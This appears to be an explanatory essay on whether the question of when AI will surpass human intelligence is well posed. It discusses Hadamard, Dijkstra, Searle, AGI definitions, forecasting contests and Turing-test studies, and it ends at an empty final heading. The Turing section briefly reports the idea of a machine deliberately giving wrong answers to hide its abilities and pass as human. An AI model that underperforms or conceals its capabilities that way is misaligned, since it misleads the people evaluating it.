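# Is "When will AI surpass human intelligence?" a well-posed question?

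## What would make the question well posed

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. The subject stayed mostly speculative for decades. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an active concern for governments, investors and laboratory heads. Forecasters answer the question "When will AI surpass human intelligence?" with dates, many of them in the 2030s.

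A date can answer the question only if the question identifies a specific event, even if nobody can predict that event. Nobody knows when the next magnitude 8 earthquake will strike Japan, but seismologists will recognise it and agree on the day it happened. It is much less clear what event would count as AI surpassing human intelligence.

### The blanks

The first term to define is "AI," which could mean one system or all machines together, and a product anyone can buy or a model that a laboratory keeps to itself. It could also include systems at any price or only those that cost less than a person's wage. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people use it for protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation, face matching and text generators. Most people who ask the question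 today presumably mean the most capable general-purpose systems, but that still leaves some of these choices open.

"Human" is just as ambiguous, since AI could be measured against the median adult, the best expert in each field, or humanity working together. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguishes parity with a human baseline from a later point, parity with the combined intellect of humanity.

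The question would also have to specify which tasks count. Exam questions are easy to score, but making sense of a cluttered room, grasping a cup and responding to someone's mood also take intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out. "Surpass" needs a margin and a standard of reliability. A system that solves a hard problem once in ten attempts does better than a person who never solves it and worse than one who always does. Someone also has to judge the result. If OpenAI declares that it has reached artificial general intelligence, its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft calls for an expert panel to judge the claim. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

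The question therefore leaves five things unspecified: the system and its cost, the people it is compared with, the tasks, the margin and reliability required, and the judge. If each could reasonably be specified in only three ways, the same six words would express 3⁵ = 243 different questions.

### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, writing about the equations of physics, called a problem well posed when it has a solution and that solution is unique. He later stressed a third condition, that the solution should change only a little when the data change a little. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, credits Richard Courant with first stating the three conditions together, while Perchik (2018), in *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge*, credits Courant and David Hilbert jointly.

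Hadamard's example shows why a well-posed problem needs stability as well as a unique solution. Laplace's equation can describe a steady temperature *u* across a flat plate. Suppose that along the edge *y* = 0 the temperature is cos(*nx*)/*n* and its slope in the *y* direction is zero. The only solution is *u*(*x*, *y*) = cos(*nx*) cosh(*ny*)/*n*. For *n* = 10, the values on the edge never exceed 0.1, yet one unit away the solution reaches about 1,100. For *n* = 20, the edge values are half as large and the solution reaches about 12 million. The solution is useless in practice because real measurements always contain errors as large as these edge values. Hadamard held that such a solution is not really a solution in the physical sense.

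Applying the three conditions to forecasts is a loose adaptation, but it has a precedent. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) uses them to check research about people. One of its examples is an experiment on whether words associated with old age make people walk more slowly. The estimated effect is 0.48 and statistically significant under one set of choices about outliers, scaling and control variables, but 0.06 and indistinguishable from zero under a similar, equally defensible set.

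For a dated forecast the conditions come out roughly as follows:

- **Existence:** some state of affairs would count as the event, so that the answer is a date or, if the event never comes, "never".
- **Uniqueness:** people who knew all the facts would name the same date.
- **Stability:** a slight change of wording, of the kind that would pass unnoticed in conversation, does not move the date far.

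Stability is the condition that fits this question least well. A mathematician can measure the size of a change in the data, but nobody can measure the distance between two wordings, so calling a change "slight" is a judgement. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition is held fixed. That shift is a fault in the forecasters. The question itself is unstable only if two similar wordings describe events that are far apart in time.

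An ill-posed problem may still be worth posing. Hadamard thought that any problem with a physical meaning could pass his test. Perchik largely agrees with him, but also quotes the mathematician G. E. Shilov's later view that problems that fail the test can have meaning too. The usual fix is to add information. Almasy describes how assuming something about the solution, such as that it is smooth, can restore stability when the data alone cannot.

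Forecasters do something similar with resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. The main instruction for drafting questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) is to define every relevant term. One of its sample questions is whether Putin and Zelensky will meet before 2026, and whoever writes such a question has to specify in advance whether a video call would count.

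Adding rules to a question can also change what it asks. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test", and he admitted that the definition was narrow. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* describes this as a surrender, in which psychologists could now score the tests but nobody could say what the scores measured. Test performance had become a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know. The epigraph of Almasy's thesis is a remark by the statistician John Tukey that a rough answer to the right question, which is often vague, is better than an exact answer to the wrong one.

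### Three different complaints

People who call the question meaningless may have quite different things in mind.

Some hold that the word "intelligent" does not apply to machines, and Dijkstra's comparison with submarines and swimming is relevant to this objection. If they are right, the question fails the existence condition, because nothing a machine did would count as intelligent. Li draws a parallel from anthropology. Researchers trained to sort every society into lines of descent tried to do so on the Pacific island of Yap, where David Schneider found that social ties ran through land, labour and care. The question of which lineage an islander belonged to had no answer, and more fieldwork would not have produced one.

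A milder complaint is that the word applies but is vague, like "bald". A man who loses his hair over twenty years does go bald, though no single hair makes the difference. A vague word has many permissible exact readings, which philosophers call precisifications. If one exact reading puts the change in 2031 and another in 2034, then "the early 2030s" is correct on both. Strictly speaking, the question has no unique answer, but the answers differ by only a few years, which doesn't matter for most purposes.

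The remaining objection is that "intelligence" covers several abilities that nobody can rank on a single scale. Kevin Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" means nothing is an example. Comparing a marathon runner with a weightlifter raises the same problem. Exact measurements of their performances don't settle who is the better athlete, because that depends on how much endurance should count against strength. Unless one of them wins at everything, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts, as the scoring tables of the decathlon do. Precise versions of the question about AI can therefore have widely different answers. If arithmetic counts most, the date is decades in the past, but if manual dexterity counts most, it may be well in the future.

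Chilson and Schwitzgebel mostly separate the last two complaints. They call "human-level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, and then raise what they consider a deeper difficulty, that general intelligence may not be one thing. Yet their main illustration of vagueness is about how to weight different abilities. Model X might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible Model Y gives a very different figure. This is the athlete's problem rather than the bald man's, and the two are easy to confuse if even a careful paper treats it as vagueness.

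In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane argues that AI systems are just computers and have no minds. He also argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational", which people apply to particular performances in context, so no single scale could rank people, machines and animals. One could accept either claim without the other. Calling "intelligent" evaluative isn't enough to establish the second claim, because "good at chess" is evaluative too, and chess ratings rank players well enough.

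### The terms forecasters use

Four terms recur in the forecasts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. Google DeepMind's definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues refer instead to most economically valuable work. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

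High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, gives this definition and another for *human-level* machine intelligence, which has the same initials but sets a different bar. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could take over every occupation completely, whether or not they have done so. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, which may come years after machines are able to do a job.

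| Term | Compared with | Tasks | Margin and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, cognitive definition | "humans" | most cognitive tasks | at least as capable; no cost given |
| AGI, economic definition | "human level" | most economically valuable work | at or above; no cost given |
| HLMI, "high-level" | human workers | every task | better and cheaper |
| HLMI, "human-level" | the median person paid for the task in 2019 | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | better; no cost given |
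| FAOL | workers in every occupation | whole occupations | complete automation possible, adoption not required |
| Superintelligence | humans | virtually all domains of interest | greatly exceeds; no cost given |

The "human-level" wording of HLMI leaves the fewest details unspecified. Machines count collectively, and the year is fixed, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better tools. But "90%" has no definite meaning until someone lists and counts the economically relevant tasks, and the wording doesn't specify who would judge.

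### Where specialists stand

Stipulated definitions would matter less if specialists agreed on what intelligence is. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions from experts, according to Notes from the Circus. In September 2026 the journalist Sara Talpos interviewed five experts for the magazine Undark on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, reports that they mostly thought machine and human intelligence were fundamentally different and gave various accounts of how. Bender, one of the five, said the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. Downes complains that none of them explained what produces the difference, and thinks that the two kinds of intelligence are fundamentally the same.

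In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature seven months before the Undark interviews, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view and answered yes. They are two philosophers, a machine-learning theorist and a linguist. The philosophy blog Leiter Reports put a similar question to its readers in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). The first to reply thought the answer had been yes for more than two years, the next wrote "of course not", and a third called "human intelligence" an incoherent term.

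Those replies nearly cover the four positions worth testing. The first is that the question is meaningless. Crane takes this position, and the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) may too, since it finds some faults in the Nature argument but objects more to the question that argument tries to answer. The second is that the question is vague but can be repaired, which anyone who writes resolution criteria must believe. The third is that the question is already clear enough and the date lies ahead. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that AGI could arrive "within the coming years", and Sarma and colleagues note that some heads of leading laboratories expect it within one to four years.

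Chen and colleagues defend the fourth position, that the question is clear and the date has passed, at least for matching people. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert work such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems, and the third is revolutionary scientific discoveries. Leading language models had already reached the first two tiers, and the argument does not require the third, which few humans reach. In the Daily Nous discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the reader Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system must form new goals of its own and pursue them adaptively, which on Conner's view language models cannot do even in principle. Both sides could accept every test score and still disagree, because they disagree about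 which tasks should count. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, that would not settle when AI *surpasses* people, because a system can match the median adult long before it outperforms the best expert in each field, and it would outperform humanity working together later still, if ever.

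## Dijkstra's comparison with submarines and swimming

People who object to calling a machine intelligent often quote a remark by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. He made it in November 1984, in a keynote address to a regional conference of the Association for Computing Machinery in Austin, Texas.

The address, *The threats to computing science* (1984, manuscript EWD898), is about computing science as a field, not artificial intelligence. Dijkstra began by observing that a reader could usually tell at a glance which part of the world a computing paper came from, even though computing scientists everywhere published in English and used the same few machines and programming languages. He thought this was because each society pressed its own wishes on researchers who were too unsure of their subject to resist, and he held the field's founders partly responsible. John von Neumann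 had drawn analogies between computers and brains that Dijkstra thought worthy of the Middle Ages. Alan Turing had "thought about criteria to settle the question of whether Machines Can Think", which Dijkstra dismissed as "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

He said nothing more about it and moved on to numerical mathematics, then to the unreliable hardware of the early years, which he considered a worse source of confusion. The remark is half a sentence of mockery in a talk about something else, so readers who want an argument have to assemble one from his other writings.

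### The wording

Many people know a different version of the remark, which calls the question about thinking computers "no more interesting than" the one about swimming submarines. The University of Scranton's *Memorable Quotes from Edsger Dijkstra (1930-2002)* prints this version. The Quotations Page's *Quotations by Author* lists both versions but gives a source only for the genuine one.

The misquotation is close to something Dijkstra did write. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he said that he had refused that morning to write a popular article on whether machines can think. He had told the editor that the question was "as ill-posed and uninteresting" as whether submarines can swim. The editor, a social scientist, thought the submarine question was very interesting too. Dijkstra retold the story in a later piece, EWD1056, which van Tuyl (2012) translated into English, and called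 the two questions equally unimportant.

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss and replaced it with a more precise one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains. Dijkstra's criticism that the question isn't "relevant" is weaker, because a question can have a good answer that makes no difference to anyone who builds or uses a computer. "Ill-posed" is a stronger criticism, but Dijkstra never explained what he thought was wrong with how the question was posed. If the submarine question fails any of Hadamard's conditions, it fails uniqueness. Two people could know everything about how a submarine works and still give different answers, because they use the word "swim" differently.

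### Why Dijkstra disliked human terms for machines

Dijkstra repeated the comparison in *On anthropomorphism in science*, a talk he gave to philosophers in September 1985, which gives the fullest account of the thinking behind it. He described a meeting of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences at which about a hundred scientists watched amoebae filmed through a microscope. For a long time they saw only grey blobs drifting. Then one amoeba began to divide, and its two halves pulled apart until only a thread joined them. When the thread broke, the whole audience sighed with relief, because everyone had felt that the halves *wanted* to get away from each other.

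Dijkstra thought that describing things in human terms explains nothing. In his mock history of physics, a stone falls because it wants to reach the centre of the earth, and a heavy stone is heavier because it is more eager to get there. When Galileo finds that heavy stones fall no faster than light ones, the theory can still account for this by adding that heavy stones are also lazier. Dijkstra also thought the habit did harm. He argued that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible compared with the differences, and that someone who describes a thing in human terms can't control which other human associations those terms bring in.

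Dijkstra's main worry was practical. A programmer who says that a program "wants" something tends to imagine being inside the program as it runs, one step after another. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (EWD1036, 1988), he used a puzzle to show why he considered this a waste of effort. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover an 8 by 8 board with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. One could try every arrangement, or one could colour the board like a chessboard. Each domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. No arrangement can work. Dijkstra wanted programmers to reason about the text of a program in this second way. He thought that imagining the program as a little person led them to follow its execution step by step instead,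 which is like trying every arrangement of the dominoes.

Dijkstra suggested that departments fine people for such talk: a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for faculty. He still objected to it in 1999, when he remarked in *Computing Science* (EWD1284) that one could easily infuriate colleagues by calling the habit "a symptom of professional immaturity".

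Dijkstra expected machines to outdo human reasoning at some things, though he objected to describing the result as a mind. In the 1988 talk he hoped that computing would offer symbolic calculation as an alternative to human reasoning, and he distinguished an alternative from an imitation because "alternatives are allowed to be better". He thought it was silly to use machines to imitate the human mind and would rather have had them imitate something better. The submarine remark therefore doesn't show that he had a low opinion of what computers could do, although some people quote it to play down AI.

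### The argument, step by step

A reasonable reconstruction of the argument has four steps:

1. People learn the word "swim" from fish, dogs and other people, all of which get through water by moving their bodies.
2. A submarine gets through water with a propeller. Whether to say that it swims is a choice about how to use the word.
3. Whichever way people choose, the submarine's speed, depth and range stay the same.
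4. "Think" is like "swim" in this respect. To say that a computer thinks, or to refuse to say it, changes nothing about what the computer can do.

The Nintil blog post *All aboard the Turing Submarine* points out that "swim" already has a usual meaning, which is to propel oneself through water by moving parts of one's body. By that meaning, submarines don't swim, because they are driven by propellers. A defender of Dijkstra could reply that the usual meaning only reflects how English speakers happened to use the word, and that they made the opposite choice with "fly". An aeroplane doesn't flap its wings, but we still say it flies, and aeronautical engineers learned nothing about lift or drag from that choice of word.

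The linguist Noam Chomsky made this reasoning more explicit than Dijkstra did. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he compares asking whether a computer plays chess or translates Chinese to asking whether aeroplanes can fly or robots can murder. He calls all of these "questions of decision, not fact", where the decision is whether to extend an ordinary word to a new case. He adds that people might fly too, since the Olympic long-jump champion covers about a tenth of the distance that the champion chicken does. A reader quoted in *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013) traces the point to Chomsky's book *Powers and Prospects*.

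If the matter really is one of decision, speakers of different languages should be able to decide differently. In *Thought*, a recorded talk, Chomsky says someone told him that people can be said to fly in Japanese but not in English. This is hearsay, and not a very good example, because English speakers also say they are flying to Tokyo when they go there by plane. A better example is the Russian verb *plavat'*, which covers what fish, bathers and ships all do, so a Russian speaker has much less reason to find Dijkstra's question odd. This difference between the verbs does not imply any difference in what submarines can do.

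Chomsky has since applied the comparison to language models. In an interview with Marusca, he described them as programs that scan enormous amounts of data for statistical regularities to guess the next word. Asked whether the dispute about thinking was only a problem of definition, he said it was the same question as whether submarines swim. His low opinion of the programs is separate from his view that we decide whether the word "thinking" applies to them. Someone who admired the programs could hold the same view.

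### Faster than a dolphin

Dijkstra's argument is about whether machines can think, which is a yes-or-no question. "When will AI surpass human intelligence?" is a question about a comparison, and such questions can have answers even when people haven't agreed on what to call the things being compared.

Timing a submarine and a dolphin over the same mile of water shows which is faster, whether or not the submarine counts as swimming. Which of them swims better depends partly on what "swim" means. If only animals can swim, the dolphin wins by default. If submarines can too, one still has to weigh speed against turning, endurance and depth, which is the same problem as comparing the marathon runner with the weightlifter.

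Dijkstra himself made comparisons of the answerable kind. The mathematician Herbert Robbins had said that nobody would ever run 100 metres in five seconds, however much anyone invested in training and machines, and that the human mind was likewise near its limit in mathematics. In the 1988 talk, Dijkstra replied that there could now be alternatives to running that were orders of magnitude more effective for getting quickly from A to B. A car does not run in the athlete's sense, but it reaches B first. Although Dijkstra thought the word "think" didn't matter, he objected to Robbins using a definition to rule out a better method. He complained that Robbins could keep his conclusion only by refusing to call anything "doing mathematics" unless people did it with their brains in the traditional way.

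The example of wheels and legs also shows that "Which gets around better?" has no answer until someone specifies the terrain. Wheels easily beat legs on a running track but lose to them on a staircase.

The interviewer Polychroniou observed that AI had surpassed people at chess, and then asked Chomsky whether machines were likely to become smarter than humans. Unlike winning at chess, being smarter has no agreed test, and AI's success at chess doesn't provide one.

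### The Metaculus Cup

Forecasting gives people and machines a shared measure, because both can answer the same questions and have their answers checked against the same events. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027. The dates are more than a year apart because they compare AI with different groups of people. Neither date depends on whether a language model "really" makes forecasts or only produces text that looks like them.

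Metaculus also runs a seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup, which both people and AI systems can enter. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AIs also took second and fifth place, and humans took third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude, whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. Metaculus gave the most points to entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the true outcome for longest. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

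Here a machine surpassed the people it competed against, on a particular day and under rules that everyone knew beforehand. It is less clear how much this proves about forecasting in general. In the previous Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a Cup has about fifty questions, stresses the role of luck, and judged at the time that people and machines were in a statistical dead heat. A few weeks before the AI victory, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing start-ups, likened such tournaments to exhibition matches.

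The strength of the opposition also matters, and the Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best in the world. In February 2026, Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters had so far kept their lead over the AI systems. By July, however, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. The Cup also covers only about four months, while many institutions need forecasts that reach years ahead. Its rule about staying closest for longest presumably favors an entrant that can revise its forecasts at any hour.

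All of these doubts are about the sample size, the quality of the field, the time horizon and the scoring rule. More tournaments, with better opponents and questions about the more distant future, would reduce them, but would not help settle a dispute about the meaning of "forecast".

### "Better and cheaper"

A few paragraphs after the submarine remark, in the same 1984 talk, Dijkstra said that computing was in a state of unjustified euphoria. The fundamental dogma of that euphoria, he said, was the comparative claim that "whatever we can do, machines can do it better and cheaper". He said that people went on believing this although they could see almost every day that products had got worse. He didn't say that the claim was irrelevant or that it depended on how one used words.

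His evidence came from his own experience. In June he tried to order a telephone for his arrival in September, and learned that the computer would drop his order after 30 days. Among the manuscripts he refereed, those written on word processors were always the worst in printing, layout, style, notation and content. He called it a lie that word processors saved time.

This evidence is weak. The telephone company could have written a better rule for its computer, and a referee's impressions are not a controlled comparison, because the people who bought word processors first may simply have been worse writers. But it is the right kind of evidence for a claim that could turn out true or false, whereas nobody would use evidence of poor performance to decide whether submarines swim. AI researchers now define high-level machine intelligence in nearly the same words, as machines doing every task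 better and more cheaply than human workers, and ask when it will arrive. Dijkstra might well have ridiculed how confident some of the answers are, but his remark about submarines gives him no reason to reject the question.

### Is thinking a matter of fact?

The weakest step in the argument is likening "think" to "swim". Once we have described how a submarine moves, we have nothing left to find out about whether it swims. Many philosophers deny that thinking is like this. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, separates doing, which anyone can observe, from thinking, which is an internal state, and accuses Turing of sliding from one to the other. On this view, a complete description of what a computer does could leave open whether it thinks, and the answer would depend on the computer rather than on how we define "think".

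The best-known argument of this kind is John Searle's, from 1980. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a set of rules for handling Chinese characters. By following the rules, the person answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would, but still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does nothing more than the person does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

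The philosopher John Haugeland drew a comparison with gems. A simulated diamond only looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real one made in a factory. People don't get to decide which is which, because the difference lies in what the stones are made of. The dispute is over whether "think" is more like "diamond" in this respect or more like "swim".

Whether machines can think is probably partly a question of usage and partly a question of fact. People use "think" for working out an answer, which a chess program does in at least some sense, and also for what goes through someone's mind, which is harder to treat as a matter of usage. Pain seems plainly to be a matter of fact, since whether a lobster suffers in boiling water depends on the lobster, whatever English speakers agree to say. In the talk in which Chomsky says that the question about machines is not factual, he also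 says that something goes on in people that we loosely call thought and know very little about. If scientists found out what it was, they could then test whether a computer has it.

Searle's argument would not change a forecast of performance, because his example assumes that the room gives good answers. Even if he is right about every computer ever built, Liang's bot still won the Metaculus Cup.

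If Searle is right and "intelligence" includes understanding, a machine that only runs a program will never equal people in intelligence, let alone surpass them, whatever its scores. The correct answer to the question would then be "never", whereas it could be a date in the next few years if "intelligence" means only performance. Two forecasters who gave those answers would not be disagreeing about the future of the technology.

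A belief about what machines lack can also lead to a testable prediction about what they will fail to do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* gives one reason its author had for doubting that language models could compete with skilled forecasters, which was that the models lack the tacit knowledge people pick up from living. In 2025 the author wrote that the best models still couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 thought they were close. *Telling the Future* still rates the models' judgement below that of people, but reports that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a human forecaster a week, and that judgement now seems a smaller part of forecasting than it used to.

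## Turing's test: a replacement question that has been answered

Alan Turing dismissed the question of whether machines can think as too meaningless to discuss, though Dijkstra later mocked him for asking it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wrote that answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions followed ordinary usage, he argued, the question would have to be answered by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He proposed a different question instead, which he described as closely related and "expressed in relatively unambiguous words".

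### The game and the forecast

The new question is based on a parlour game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper the machine plays against a man instead of a woman, and scholars still disagree about whether it was meant to imitate a woman or just a human being. In the usual version today, a person and a machine both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to pick the person.

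The participants type their messages so that looks and voices don't affect the result, since Turing wanted to test intellectual abilities and not physical ones. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says elsewhere that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

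Turing granted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it lost the imitation game, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He answered that nobody need worry about it if some machine did play well. Passing was supposed to be good evidence of thinking, though a machine that failed might still be able to think.

Turing believed that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes of questioning. That much storage is about 125 megabytes.

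Turing's forecast specifies nearly everything that "When will AI surpass human intelligence?" leaves blank. The system is a digital computer of a stated size, the task is typed conversation, the judge is an average interrogator, and the margin is at most 70% correct identifications after five minutes. Only the cost is missing, and perhaps a description of the human opponent. Anyone can check the forecast by running the game many times and comparing the percentage of correct identifications with 70%.

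### How the forecast fared

Turing was wrong about the date. No program could do this by 2000, and in three-party games with early language models, interrogators still identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

The first good results came from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. Their 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used a simpler game in which each interrogator talked to a single partner for five minutes. Interrogators took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real humans 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. But an interrogator with only one partner has nobody to compare it with and may suspect everyone.

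Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, switched to the three-party game that Turing had described. They recruited 126 undergraduates and, separately, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The two groups played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

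Some models got a minimal prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experimenters included ELIZA to check that interrogators weren't guessing at random, since random guessers would do no better against ELIZA than against the other systems.

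With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, which means that interrogators picked it over the real person almost three times out of four. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. Turing's forecast was about how often the interrogator is right, and the published counts give that figure for each group:

| Machine | Correct identifications, undergraduates | Correct identifications, Prolific workers |
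|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 83% | 75% |

Both models with the persona are well under Turing's 70%. Jones and Bergen set a harder standard, counting a machine as passing only if interrogators did no better than chance, and both models met it. Without the persona, the models met Turing's threshold among the Prolific workers and narrowly missed it among the undergraduates. The figures without the persona come from only 53 to 76 games each, so they could easily be off by ten points.

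They also needed far bigger machines than Turing had imagined. LLaMa has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Even at one binary digit each, they would take up about 400 times the storage he forecast.

ELIZA's score is more troubling, because a program from the 1960s came within sampling error of Turing's mark among the Prolific workers. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Hardly anyone in 1970 expected computers to be polite, so the same program may well do better now than it would have then. How hard it is to reach Turing's fixed 70% mark therefore depends on what interrogators expect of machines.

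The final version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a replication with games of fifteen minutes instead of five. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Interrogators had nearly three times as many messages to judge from, but still did no better than chance against the two language models.

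In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to fail in Finnish because models see much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026, 36 participants questioned another person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Their final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is too small to show that the participants were at chance, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval is about 68% correct, just inside Turing's limit.

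The Finnish result also weakens a doubt about the American one. The San Diego researchers had to invent a persona for their models, and Benjamin Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. In the Finnish study, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions from a description of the game, and Segersven and Henttonen added only a rule about the length of its answers.

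Small changes to the rules therefore don't move the date much. Whether the test uses one partner or two, lasts five minutes or fifteen, or sets the pass mark at 50% or 70%, machines first passed in about 2024 or 2025, a quarter of a century later than Turing forecast. Changing the medium matters more. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a voice version in which listeners took the best system for a human 38% of the time in English and 37% in Chinese, compared with 87% and 70% for real speakers. Turing had ruled voices out, so this doesn't count against his forecast, but many people who hear that AI has passed the Turing test won't know that voices were excluded. Group conversation may also be harder. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged which of the others were human, and the models passed for human only some of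 the time.

### Why the argument went on

Just before giving his forecast, Turing wrote that the original question couldn't be dropped altogether, because "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution". Right after it, he made a second prediction, that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Checking the second prediction would require a survey of how people talk, much like the Gallup poll he had made fun of on his first page. It has also done worse than the first. In 2026, readers of Leiter Reports were still contradicting one another about whether language models have human-level intelligence.

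One reason is that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen analysed, although Turing had imagined them asking about chess, sums and sonnets. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about the witness's feelings, opinions or sense of humour in half. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. A witness's not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that the witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly measure intelligence. But they don't accept that the models succeeded through simple tricks alone, because a model can win half its games only by seeming more human than half of the people it plays against.

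People can fail the game too. Sociologists have used it for two decades to study whether members of one group can pass as members of another. According to Segersven and Henttonen, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. Their difficulty isn't evidence about their intelligence. Similarly, we learn little about the minds of the San Diego undergraduates from the fact that their fellow students usually picked GPT-4.5 as the human instead of them.

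The game also can't show when AI *surpasses* people. At best, it could date the moment when machines match people in conversation. GPT-4.5 beat its human opponents only at seeming human. A machine far better than any person at mathematics would have to hide its ability, as Turing's machine does when it gets the sum wrong. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that proposes no longer asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human.

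An older objection is that no performance would be enough to show that a machine thinks. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could be sure that other people think either. Instead of arguing about this, he said, we have a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He wanted to extend the convention to machines that could answer questions about their sonnets as well as a student in an oral exam.

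### Is human-level intelligence already here?

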